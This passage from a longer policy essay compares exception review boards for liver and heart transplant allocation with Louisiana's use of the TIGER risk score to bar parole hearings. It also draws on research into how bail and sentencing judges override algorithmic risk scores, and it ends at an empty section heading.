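*United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates* (Gish, Wong and colleagues, 2015) tested how much the region mattered. The researchers obtained 6,533 applications that hospitals submitted between 2005 and 2008, mostly for conditions that national policy did not cover. One analyst coded the diagnoses blind and others checked the coding. Removing appeals and renewals left 3,060 patients, whom they followed until July 2013.

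One region denied no first requests, while another denied 45.3 percent. The gap persisted among patients with the same diagnosis. For ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen) that drugs no longer controlled, the other ten regions denied between 24 and 80 percent of requests. Gish and colleagues had no direct measure of how sick each patient was, so some regions may have received weaker cases, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

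The boards approved requests from some patients and refused others; 82 percent of the approved patients eventually got a transplant, compared with 66 percent of the refused patients. Refused patients also had a death rate on the waiting list about a third higher. The difference in death rates is hard to interpret because approval took many patients off the list before they could get worse. A region's denial rate did not fully explain its results. The region that refused nobody gave transplants to 77 percent of its applicants, about the national average.

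The federal government said in 1998 that organ allocation should not depend on "accidents of geography". Nobody could defend the differences between regions' criteria, even though each regional board could defend its own. Gish and colleagues point out that patients with money could also seek out hospitals with high approval rates and short waits.

### One board, three panels

On 14 May 2019, OPTN replaced the regional liver boards with a National Liver Review Board. The board has separate panels for adult cancers, other adult conditions and children. Hospitals appoint the members, who serve for a year at a time.

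Under OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2020), a panel of five randomly chosen members has seven days to vote on each request. Four must agree, the threshold John Fetterman wanted for commuting life sentences in Pennsylvania. A hospital that loses can appeal to the same five members, then to a weekly conference call where one of its doctors can argue the case, and finally to OPTN's liver committee. If too few members join the call two weeks running, the patient gets the exception automatically, the reverse of Nevada's rule on absences.

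Only hospitals can appeal, so a patient whose doctors decline to ask for an exception has no way to reach the board, however good her case is.

According to OPTN, the hospital has to request a specific score, justify it, and explain how the patient's condition compares with that of other patients with that score. Each panel also has written guidance on the conditions it sees most often. For example, *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance* (McDermott, 2025) describes a revision for patients with fluid around the lungs, which calls for proof that staff drained at least a litre on four occasions in the past four to six weeks. Reviewers don't have to follow the guidance, and some of its criteria are deliberately broad.

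Many exception requests are approved without a reviewer. OPTN policy sets out criteria for nine diagnoses, including liver cancer, and a patient who meets the criteria for one of them automatically gets a standard score if the hospital accepts it. Exceptions last 90 days, and since September 2020 most cancer renewals have also been approved automatically.

The board also changed how many points an exception is worth. *MELD Exception Score* (Heimbach, Hirose and colleagues, 2017) describes the old schedule. A cancer patient waited six months, received a score of 28, and then moved up every three months to a maximum of 34. Other standard exceptions started at 22 and also rose every three months. These patients gained priority by waiting, even if their disease had not progressed. Meanwhile the median score at transplant kept rising, which transplant doctors call "MELD creep". A patient without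 an exception then had to become sicker to compete, which gave her doctors a reason to request an exception for her too.

Under the new system, most exception scores depend on the median score of recent transplant recipients near the donor's hospital. A typical exception is worth that median minus three. If the median is 30, the patient gets 27, and if it rises to 33, he gets 30. He keeps the same position relative to other patients and gains nothing by waiting. But his score varies with each liver, so his doctors cannot tell him in advance exactly where he will rank.

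### What changed after 2019

Foutz compared the last two years of the regional boards with two years under the national board, beginning in February 2020.

| | Regional boards, 2017–19 | National board, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
| First requests approved automatically | 20% | 32% |
| First requests denied | 6% | 16% |
| Average time to a decision | 5.7 days | 4.1 days |
| Adult liver transplants that went to patients with exceptions | 32% | 18% |
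| Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 patient-years: no exception | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 patient-years: exception for a condition other than cancer | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Human reviewers became stricter than the table suggests, because its denial rates include requests that were approved automatically. Reviewers denied about 8 percent of the first requests they decided before the change and 24 percent after it. Some of that increase could come from easy cases moving to automatic approval, but the denial rate for all first requests, including automatic approvals, also more than doubled.

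The last two rows are the best evidence that the new system ranked people more fairly. Under the regional boards, patients with non-cancer exceptions were less likely to die or become too sick than patients without exceptions, so they probably had more priority than their condition justified. Under the national board, the two groups had almost the same risk. Foutz, Noreen and colleagues (2022) conclude in *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board* that more livers went to sicker patients who had no exception. These results cannot be credited to the board alone, because the COVID-19 pandemic and a new policy on how far livers travel both began in early 2020.

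Stricter review may also have harmed some of the patients who were refused exceptions. Among patients whose first request failed, deaths and removals rose from 10 to 20 per 100 patient-years. Foutz treats this increase as statistically insignificant because the two confidence intervals overlap, but that test is too demanding. A direct comparison of the two rates suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. Even so, the later rate was close to the rate for patients without exceptions, so the refused patients were not in unusual danger compared with others on the list.

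A hospital whose request is denied can file a new one instead of appealing. Foutz found 685 such cases under the national board, and 56 percent succeeded. An appeal returns to the same five reviewers, but a new request goes to a fresh random group. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 60 percent chance of favouring a borderline case. The chance of getting at least four of the five votes is then 34 percent on the first attempt and 56 percent over two attempts. Hospitals that know to file again will get more exceptions than hospitals that accept the first denial, even when their patients are equally deserving.

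The more recent figures are for cancer requests that did not qualify for automatic approval. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) summarises an analysis of 4,179 first requests, filed for 3,124 patients between July 2022 and July 2024. Reviewers approved 84 percent and denied 15 percent, and hospitals withdrew the rest after approval. Denied patients had more and larger tumours than approved patients, and almost three times the level of a protein linked to liver cancer.

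Scott Biggins, one of the researchers, said this shows that automation "didn't go too far", since human reviewers still caught the complicated cases. He chairs the OPTN committee responsible for the system, so he has some stake in that conclusion. The data show that reviewers responded to medically relevant facts, but not whether the 84 percent deserved approval. The researchers left out the automatic approvals, so the data also cannot reveal mistakes among them.

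The denials also show that reviewers consider more than urgency. A patient with an aggressive cancer may be in greater danger than one with a small tumour, but a transplant is less likely to save him. *CTAG-Hearts Adjudication Panel Terms of Reference Review*, by Dalzell, Simmonds and colleagues, describes long-standing doubt about whether the British panel that adjudicates urgent heart cases should judge how urgent a patient's need is or whether he is suitable for a transplant at all.

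### Hearts: the exception comes before the review

Since October 2018, OPTN has sorted adults waiting for a heart into six statuses, mostly by test results and the treatment they need. The categories are fixed and involve no machine learning. A hospital can request a higher status for a patient who does not meet its criteria but whose need is equally urgent.

The patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital submits the form. A regional board reviews the request afterwards, and the patient keeps the status through any appeal. This delays the lower ranking much as a stay delays an execution. But a stay leaves the reviewer free to decide either way, whereas the board cannot reverse a heart transplant that takes place before it rules.

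In *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) used the national registry to find out how often patients received a heart before a board reviewed their exception request. Between October 2018 and May 2025, hospitals requested exceptions for 11,508 adults, or 38 percent of everyone who joined the list. The boards approved 96.9 percent of 32,714 requests. Requests took a median of three days to reach the board, and 3,007 patients received a heart before their request got there.

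The board later denied the exception for 174 of these recipients. Ahn and colleagues estimated what status each would have had without it. Of the 86 who received hearts at status 2, half would have been at status 4 and more than a quarter at status 6, the lowest for active patients. The true number of transplants under exceptions that were later denied is probably higher than 174, because the registry does not record when boards make their decisions. If each review took three days after the form arrived, the count would be 226.

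Records of the order in which hospitals received offers were available for 163 of the 174 hearts. Without the exceptions, those hearts could have been offered to 11,374 other candidates, though each heart could have gone to only one of them. Within six weeks, 34 percent of those candidates had received another heart, and 163 (1.4 percent) had died or become too sick for a transplant. This number matches the number of hearts by coincidence. Nobody can say how many of these 163 candidates would have accepted one of the hearts and survived.

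One reason to review later is that a patient in heart failure may not live long enough for a board to vote. Ahn and colleagues answer that only 1.1 percent of patients died or became too sick before the board received their forms. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the patients already had the higher status during those few days, and a quarter of them got a heart. Some might have died while waiting at their original status. The estimates for the 174 also assume that their hospitals would not have run new tests or changed treatment after an early denial.

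The liver board takes about four days on average, which offers some support for reviewing exceptions before they take effect. For hearts, a compromise might be to let the most urgent exceptions take effect at once, with a vote required within a day, and have less urgent ones wait for review. OPTN's heart committee has discussed both advance review and a hybrid.

### Why hospitals keep asking

Like the volunteer lawyers in Obama's clemency initiative, a doctor acts for the person who comes to her. If an exception might help her patient and is easy to request, she has good reason to ask for one. When doctors at other hospitals do the same, her patient drops in the ranking unless she does too. Even if every request is honest, together they make the ranking less reliable.

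Hospitals have little to lose by requesting an exception for a heart patient. The upgrade is immediate, the board will almost certainly approve it, and the transplant may happen before anyone reviews the request. If the board denies the exception after the transplant, the hospital goes before OPTN's heart committee and may face discipline. But Ahn and colleagues found no public information on whether anyone investigated the 174 cases.

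Exceptions grew to between 30 and 40 percent of listings under the 2018 system, which was meant to reduce them by adding more statuses. By July 2025, exceptions accounted for more than 60 percent of adult assignments to status 1 and more than half of those to status 2, according to the heart committee's minutes (OPTN, 2025). Earlier research that Ahn and colleagues cite found that patients with exceptions were less likely to die waiting than patients who met the standard criteria for the same status.

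Some hospitals requested exceptions for none of their heart patients and others for all of them, with a median of 26 percent. The regional boards all approved between 94.5 and 97.9 percent of requests. A heart patient's chances of getting an exception therefore depend more on whether the hospital asks than on which board hears the case, whereas liver patients' chances in 2005–08 depended on the board. An audit of heart exceptions that measured only disagreement between reviewers would miss most of the problem.

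A board can approve most appeals without being lax. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* reports that a British panel approved 86 percent of appeals from patients outside the standard criteria for joining the liver list. The panel received only 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, about 15 a year. Of the adults who then had transplants, 98 percent were alive a year later. British hospitals seem to have appealed mainly for patients with strong cases.

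Tightening the main rule can also increase demand for exceptions. After OPTN redefined the most urgent categories for children awaiting hearts in 2016, exceptions rose markedly within a year, and the increase varied by region. In September 2025, OPTN made status 2 harder to get for adults with certain temporary heart pumps, who must now show that drugs failed to stabilise them first. According to that month's minutes, the heart committee expected exception requests to rise at first (OPTN, 2025).

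At the same meeting, the committee decided to reform heart exceptions, possibly with a single national board for adults. The existing boards handle between 800 and 3,900 forms a month, so a national board would need many reviewers or a way to settle simple requests without reviewers. The reform was still being planned in December 2025, according to OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025).

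A national board alone would not be enough. Children's heart transplants have had one, with written guidance, since 2021. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* (Harris, Bearl and Wright, 2025) examined 591 requests to the board and found that only 55 percent followed the guidance. The board approved 97 percent of the requests that followed it and 85 percent of those that didn't, so hospitals had little reason to follow it.

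### Turning frequent exceptions into rules

The liver system comes closer than any pardon board to Beccaria's ideal of leniency written into the law, because OPTN regularly turns common exceptions into standard ones.

In 2025, for instance, OPTN's liver committee reviewed 13 conditions that still needed a panel's approval. Only five diagnoses in the adult guidance had a recommended score, so two patients with the same disease could receive different scores. The committee found that the median score reviewers had approved for the 13 conditions was three points below the local transplant median. It recommended that score for conditions that lacked a recommendation, and the local median itself for more severe cases. The new standard in effect came from reviewers' decisions in individual cases. A recommended score benefits patients even if their hospitals are bad at writing persuasive requests,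 and it gives reviewers more time for unusual cases.

A rule made from exceptions can overcompensate, and it then does so for everyone in the category. *Impact of Median MELD at Transplant Minus 3 National Policy* (2023) notes that liver cancer patients had too little priority without extra points, but that the points gave them too much. In Foutz's data for 2017–19, cancer patients with scores between 29 and 32 died or became too sick for a transplant at a rate of 22 per 100 patient-years, compared with 111 for patients with the same scores and no exception. OPTN lowered the cancer scores in 2019, but the old schedule had already sent many livers to people who could have waited longer.

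Automatic approval can also attract more requests. Biggins told UPMC that a more efficient system lets hospitals "more freely advocate" for their patients. That helps people whose doctors used to think a request was not worth the trouble, but it will also bring more weak requests unless the criteria are clear.

Some flaws in a formula are hard to find through individual requests for exceptions. Women tend to have less muscle than men and therefore less creatinine in their blood. Under the original MELD formula, a woman with a creatinine of 1.2 would score two points below a man with 1.5, even if their kidneys were equally damaged. Nothing in her file would look unusual, so her doctors might not think to ask for an exception. Researchers found the problem by comparing results across many patients, and MELD 3.0 gives women 1.33 extra points.

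HCPLive (2026) quotes specialists who say that MELD 3.0 did not fully remove the inequities, and that very small men face similar barriers. These men get no extra points because the formula uses sex and not body size.

A more complex model could account for more differences between patients, so fewer would need exceptions. Dale and colleagues describe a machine-learning alternative to MELD, developed in 2018, that reduced deaths in simulations. OPTN chose MELD 3.0 partly because it was easier to check and understand. That also helps the review board, because doctors can see exactly which facts the formula leaves out and base their requests on them.

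For hearts, Ahn and colleagues recommend a score based on five blood measurements and the patient's use of certain heart pumps or life support, to identify the most urgent patients among those requesting exceptions. Daniel Ahn has made a similar argument about children's hearts. According to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), he said that the national board had failed to match priority to survival because it kept a crude system of three statuses. When many patients need exceptions, the categories themselves are probably wrong, and a better board can only partly make up for that.

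### Where the comparison with punishment fails

Incentives in the federal pardon office favour refusal, but those on the transplant review boards are almost the reverse. Transplant reviewers come from hospitals that file their own requests, so they may be lenient in the hope that others will be lenient to them. They could also be tempted to refuse a patient who is competing with one of their own for an organ. OPTN's *Review boards* shows that the heart system sends each region's adult requests to a different region. This precaution has not made the boards strict.

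Transplant boards also have a way to check their work that pardon boards lack. If patients with exceptions die on the waiting list far less often than others with the same score, the exceptions are too generous. Pardon boards can count how many released prisoners reoffend, but that doesn't show whether the original sentences were too harsh. Because transplant boards do not judge guilt, they also don't need to ask for remorse, a demand that kept Andrew Malkinson in prison.

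The most important difference from clemency is that a transplant exception moves other patients down the list. A governor who commutes a sentence may expose the public to some risk, but he does not send anyone else to prison. The displaced patients cannot object because they never hear about the exception, whereas the widow in Travis Comeslast's case could at least oppose his release. OPTN requires hospitals to compare their patient with others at the same score, which gives the displaced patients some protection if reviewers take the requirement seriously.

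This makes exceptions easier to justify than mercy. An exception for a cancer patient serves the purpose of the ranking, because he is in more danger than his score indicates. If a transplant board moved up a patient whose score was accurate because he had three small children, it would be giving away someone else's place, whereas a state that shows mercy gives up part of a punishment it was entitled to impose.

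The same objection applies to Pell's third complaint, her plea for mercy because of her illness. The city could set aside a few flats each year for extreme hardship, and announce the number in advance, instead of giving her the next flat. Everyone on the list would then wait slightly longer, and no official would have to take a flat from a particular applicant to help her.

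## Risk scores in parole and bail, with and without human override

Since August 2024, Louisiana has refused a parole hearing to any prisoner whom a computerised score rates as a moderate or high risk of reoffending. Parole is supervised release before the end of a sentence. Many states show their parole boards a risk score, but seven experts told ProPublica that only Louisiana uses one to rule people out automatically. American bail judges usually see a score too, but they can ignore it. Comparing the two arrangements helps to show what people add when they can override a score.

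### A tool for choosing classes

The score is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a programme meant to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to identify the people most likely to return and give them a great deal of counselling, therapy and job training.

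Most of what goes into TIGER is fixed by the time someone reaches prison, including the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and any earlier parole that the state revoked. Nothing in the score reflects what the person has done in prison to change. That omission made sense when the score was used to decide who needed a class, because nobody had taken the classes yet. But when the same score is used to decide who can ask for release, finishing every class on offer doesn't help.

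The cut-off between "low" and "moderate" has the same problem. In their research review *Man and Machine* (2026), Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi point out that setting such a threshold is a question of values, because a lower one catches more future offenders but also flags more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody should expect one cut-off to suit both counselling and parole decisions, because a prisoner wrongly flagged for counselling sits through some sessions he didn't need, while one wrongly flagged for parole may spend years longer in prison.

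Risk tools in general are also not accurate enough to make the line unimportant. Researchers often measure accuracy by how frequently a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who went on to offend above a randomly chosen person who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report scores between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools used before trial. Most tools of this kind use conventional statistical formulas rather than machine learning, and simulations give mixed evidence on whether machine learning would do better.

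### From a faster route to a locked door

Senator Patrick McMath's bill, which Governor Jeff Landry signed on 5 March 2024, requires every Louisiana prisoner seeking parole to have a low-risk rating and win a unanimous vote. Judging by the deletions and additions in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), a low-risk rating used to be one of several conditions for an easier vote. A prisoner who met them all could win parole with two votes on a three-member panel, while others could still seek parole but needed all three votes. (The parole board describes the old law differently, as requiring unanimity only for limited categories of prisoner.) The Act also requires three years without a major disciplinary offence, up from one. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August 2024.

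The panel can still refuse parole to a prisoner with a low score for any reason it finds persuasive, but it cannot release one with a moderate score. It can also take back a grant of parole at any time before the prisoner leaves prison. If the panel fails to notify victims or prosecutors properly, those victims or prosecutors can appeal against its order, and the appeal suspends the release. The Act gives the prisoner no way to contest his rating.

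Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* requires the rating to come from a "validated risk assessment instrument" that the corrections secretary approves, but it does not name TIGER. The secretary, who runs the prisons, can therefore change who gets a hearing by approving a different tool. An older part of the statute described a risk tool that the parole committee could consider and that would also help staff plan treatment. Another part still requires the committee to weigh each prisoner's conduct, attitude and education in prison, but for thousands of people the committee can no longer act on what it finds.

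### Allen and Alexander

Alonzo Allen received a 40-year sentence in 2012 for drug offences and carrying a gun. The state had revoked his parole twice before, and guards had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. The risk instrument TIGER rated him a moderate risk. At his hearing in 2021, the prison's warden praised his work on his addictions and noted that he kept taking classes after he had earned the maximum time off for them. A board member, Alvin Roche', asked whether TIGER might be wrong about him. Allen said it was, and the panel voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica interviewed him nearly four years later, he was working full-time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

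Calvin Alexander had the same score and a similar record. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences, and had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment. He was also 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He had broken the terms of an earlier parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, which counted heavily against him. Two months before his September 2024 hearing, the prison sent him a letter cancelling it.

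Allen's success alone does not show that his score was wrong. If 40 in every 100 people with a given rating reoffend, 60 don't, and Allen could be one of the 60 even if the tool has no flaw. The panel's job was to look for signs of which group he belonged to. The panel might still have refused Alexander if it had heard him, but he had two arguments that the score could not take into account. He could ask for an exception because he had changed, and for mercy because five more years would be very hard on a sick old man, although his health also bears on how much harm he could do.

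### The sponsors' argument

McMath told a Senate committee that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release, and that he wanted the system to run more efficiently. But in the two years before Landry took office, the board approved nearly half of the people it heard, so its docket cannot have consisted mostly of hopeless cases. ProPublica also points out that the board's caseload fell by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, though that alone doesn't refute McMath, since a shrinking docket can still be full of weak cases.

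Landry argued on safety grounds that early release freed unrepentant criminals who "come back into the system again and again". But Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) cites state figures showing that 22.2 percent of people released on parole returned to custody within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those who left at the end of their sentences. The difference suggests that the board was choosing reasonably well, that supervision worked, or both. It doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, because the board had picked people it thought were safe.

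A better argument for the law, which its sponsors seem not to have stressed, is that it makes some decisions more consistent. Before 2024, some board members refused everyone with a moderate score, while others gave the score little weight. Tony Marabella, a former judge on the board, cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished. A prisoner's chances therefore depended on which members heard his case. A fixed rule removes that variation for people above the cutoff, but it remains for everyone below, and the requirement of unanimity makes it worse.

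Many people whom the score excludes from a hearing will leave prison early anyway, because other laws reward good behaviour with automatic release. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole now checks what supervision these people should have, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, but the state will still free some people it considers too risky for a hearing without any panel deciding that they are ready.

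### Fewer hearings and fewer votes

The average number of people paroled each month fell from 32 in 2023 to six in the first months after the law took effect. It rose to between nine and ten in 2025. The table uses Verite News for the earlier period and the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole for the later years.

| | Cases heard | Paroled | Share paroled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 1,785 | 858 | 48% |
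| 2024 | 343 | 71 | 21% |
| 2025 | 391 | 114 | 29% |

TIGER caused only part of this. The board held no hearings until 20 March 2024 because new members were in training, and the law applied only from August. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, also argues that reforms in 2017 made many more people eligible, and that after the board worked through their cases, a larger share of those left had committed violent or sexual crimes. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score between 1 August and 13 December 2024, which is the most direct measure of its effect but excludes people whose hearings were never scheduled. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating, although many of them were ineligible for parole for other reasons.

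The falling share of approvals is harder to attribute to the score, because removing everyone above low risk should leave a safer group and lead the panels to approve more of them. In 2025 they approved 29 percent, far below the old rate. Abbott's point about more serious crimes may explain some of the gap, but the rest probably comes from the voting rule and the people voting. Panels must be unanimous, so one member can block parole, as with life sentences in Pennsylvania. Landry has appointed five of the seven members, and two of them, Carolyn Stapleton and Steve Prator, voted for parole in only about 21 percent of their cases.

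Prator cast the only vote against Tyrone Charles, who was 53 and had been in prison since his arrest for armed robbery at 20. Prator was Shreveport's police chief when his detectives investigated that robbery. His vote may have been sincere, but a review process with safeguards against conflicts of interest would have given the case to someone else.

Four of the five panel members voted to free Ray Soileau, but Stapleton's vote blocked his release. Soileau was serving 14 years for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him. His mother, who has one leg and needs his help, begged the panel to free him, as did the assistant chief of the police department whose officers he had fought. Soileau would have needed a unanimous vote even under the old law, because he had attacked an officer, but under the new law he must wait five years to try again instead of two.

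James Austin, a corrections researcher, estimates that Louisiana's prison population will nearly double in six years, from about 28,000 to 55,800. It has grown by about 1,700 since Landry took office, which is too little to test the forecast. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) discusses work by the Crime and Justice Institute, which also predicts that the population will double by 2034 and estimates that new prisons will cost $2 billion.

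### Changing the rules after the sentence

The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Louisiana's rule seems to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and a prisoner can do nothing to lower his score.

A Texas case offers her some support. Richard Kyles went to prison for life in 1975, when a simple majority of a parole panel could release him. Texas later required two-thirds of the whole board. Clarke reports in *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* that the federal appeals court for Texas and Louisiana held that applying the new rule to people like Kyles might be unconstitutional. A rule that cancels the hearing looks more severe than one that raises the number of votes needed. But the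 court found only a possible violation, and a prisoner normally has to show a significant risk that the change will keep him in prison longer. Alexander could point to Allen as evidence, but a prisoner whom the old board would probably have refused would have a weaker claim.

### What the Board of Pardons can still do

A prisoner whom the score excludes from parole can still ask for a commutation, which Louisiana law treats separately. Under Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.4.1*, the committee may order parole only in the best interest of society, "not as an award of clemency". The Board of Pardons has wider grounds. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the risk assessment as one part of its investigation, along with factors such as rehabilitation, time served and whether the original sentence was disproportionately harsh. A poor score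 weighs heavily against an applicant, but it does not stop the members from hearing him. The Board of Pardons therefore works as a clemency channel for prisoners whom TIGER excludes from parole, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

It also has a more lenient voting rule, requiring only four of its five members to agree. Soileau's four votes were not enough for parole but would have been enough for a clemency recommendation. Clemency also requires the governor's signature, which he can refuse.

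The five members of the Board of Pardons, including Stapleton and Prator, also sit on the parole committee. Someone who wants relief from the parole system therefore has to ask mostly the same people, and then the governor who signed the law that excluded him. The question and the voting rule are different, but he still has no independent reviewer.

The Louisiana Board of Pardons' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that on 25 March the board recommended all seven pardon applicants and three of the five commutation applicants. On 6 July it recommended both pardon applicants but only two of the 12 commutation applicants. Two meetings are a small sample, but Delaware's board is also much more willing to forgive people who are already free. One prisoner in July, Joseph Lambert, appears to have lost with three votes in favour and one against. If the entry is right, the missing fifth vote had the same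 effect as a vote to refuse.

The form of a commutation also matters. In March the board recommended reducing all three successful prisoners' sentences to "99 years w/IPE", which probably means immediate parole eligibility. If so, a prisoner who wins four votes and the governor's signature must still go before the parole committee, where he would apparently need a low-risk rating and a unanimous vote. The risk score he sought clemency to avoid could therefore still keep him in prison. Edward Ward, who was convicted of second-degree murder, received a more favorable recommendation in July, when the Louisiana Board of Pardons voted 5-0 to recommend cutting his sentence to time served.

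An earlier dispute shows how easily procedure can block this route. In 2023, after Governor John Bel Edwards said that he opposed the death penalty, 56 people on Louisiana's death row asked for their sentences to be commuted to life imprisonment. Landry, then the attorney general, advised that they had missed the board's deadline, and the board sent the petitions back. Edwards asked it to consider them anyway, and it scheduled some hearings, but prosecutors sued. Under a settlement, the board first had to decide whether each prisoner should have a full hearing, and it refused one in every case it considered. Edwards left office in January 2024 without commuting any of the sentences, because he could not do so without the board's recommendation.

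The board expects more commutation requests as the parole restrictions take hold. It will need more hearing time to give those requests the attention that parole panels used to give.

### Outcomes nobody can see

Bail offers the best evidence on whether Louisiana's panels, if they regained the power to override TIGER, would make better decisions than those based on the score alone. Judges setting bail are free to depart from the recommendation, and researchers can follow thousands of defendants, although the data still have a large gap.

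When a judge jails a defendant whose risk score favored release, nobody learns whether the judge was right, because the defendant has no chance to miss his court date or commit a crime outside jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They could assume that the defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but the judge may have jailed him because of something the score left out, such as a threat he made in court. Jailed defendants may then be more dangerous than their scores suggest, and the assumption would make the judge look needlessly harsh.

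Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, found a partial way round this problem. Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court, while a more lenient judge releases 80 and 19 miss court. The ten extra releases led to five extra missed appearances, so the estimated risk for defendants whom only the strict judge would jail is 50 percent. This works only if the lenient judge also releases everyone the strict judge does, which is at best roughly true. The method also can't estimate the risk for defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions for them.

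"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" trained a machine-learning model on defendants' records and simulated the results if it had made the bail decisions. The model could have cut failures, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent without more failures. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. When strict judges jailed extra people, they chose them from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they were harsh on low-risk people accused of serious crimes and lenient towards high-risk people accused of minor ones.

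This is the strongest evidence for relying on scores, but it came from a simulation of an advanced model that no court was using. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes. Replacing their decisions with a model's where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but the effect of replacing every decision was ambiguous and depended on how one weighs jailing people against letting them offend.

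### Most overrides make predictions worse

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) used the random assignment of cases to 62 bail judges to compare misconduct among the people each judge released with misconduct among the people an algorithm would have released at the same overall rate. When they overrode the algorithm, about 10 percent of the judges did better than it and about 90 percent did worse. Most of those who did worse did no better than if they had picked cases at random.

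That is only about six judges, so any account of what made them good is tentative. The researchers collected details from case files that the algorithm had not used. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges often jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which the score also left out but which did little to predict misconduct.

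These judges saw more than the formula did, but most would have predicted better if they had ignored the extra information. This finding weakens the simplest argument for human review, that people have more information. But a blanket ban on overrides would also discard the decisions of the judges who used the information well. A court could identify those judges by tracking results, though that would take a lot of cases.

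In a field experiment covering 1,891 cases, researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula with nine factors and no machine learning. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) and an earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) report that judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Seeing the score did not significantly change their errors in predicting reoffending, whether the defendants were men or women, white or non-white. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the formula on its own would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did.

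Differences in the tools, the courts or the methods may explain why Kleinberg's algorithm outperformed the judges and the Public Safety Assessment did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have so far had at most a modest effect on what judges do, and that the evidence does not show judges relying on them too much. In one laboratory study, people given a score changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases. In another, the score improved people's predictions, but they still did worse than the score alone. Ben Green, a co-author of the second study, has since become a prominent critic of laws that rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe.

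These experiments measure how advice affects judges who already have full discretion, so they don't test Louisiana's rule. Nobody has randomly assigned prisoners to panels with and without the power to override a score.

### Leniency for the young, severity for Black defendants

Virginia gave its sentencing judges a risk score in the early 2000s to help them divert low-risk, non-violent offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, 2024) found that the score influenced sentences but found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Judges also used it less over time.

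One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of further crime, so it raised their risk scores, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because the young are less to blame. A judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old may have predicted the risk accurately and decided that something else mattered more, but a researcher who measures only reoffending will count the decision as a poor prediction. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overstated judges' errors for this reason.

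They also found that judges departed from the recommendations in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants, which is much harder to defend. Alex Albright found something similar in bail decisions in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the default, and among moderate-risk defendants they did so more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Some of the racial gap also arose because judges in whiter counties changed their bail decisions more after the law passed.

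Fairer scores would not remove this disparity, because it came from the departures. Abolishing departures, as Louisiana has done with lenient ones, would not solve the problem either, because the scores carry disparities of their own. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners. Stevenson told ProPublica that Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but that Black people face more drug arrests and convictions because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. A score that counts drug convictions therefore makes people from heavily policed neighbourhoods appear riskier. Using employment history has a similar effect on people who grew up where there were few jobs.

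In later work, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases, apparently because they could blame the recommendation if the defendant committed a crime. A unanimous board seems to give Pennsylvania's governors similar protection from blame. Louisiana's law gives this protection only for refusals, since a low score does not require anyone to grant release.

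### When the score itself is wrong

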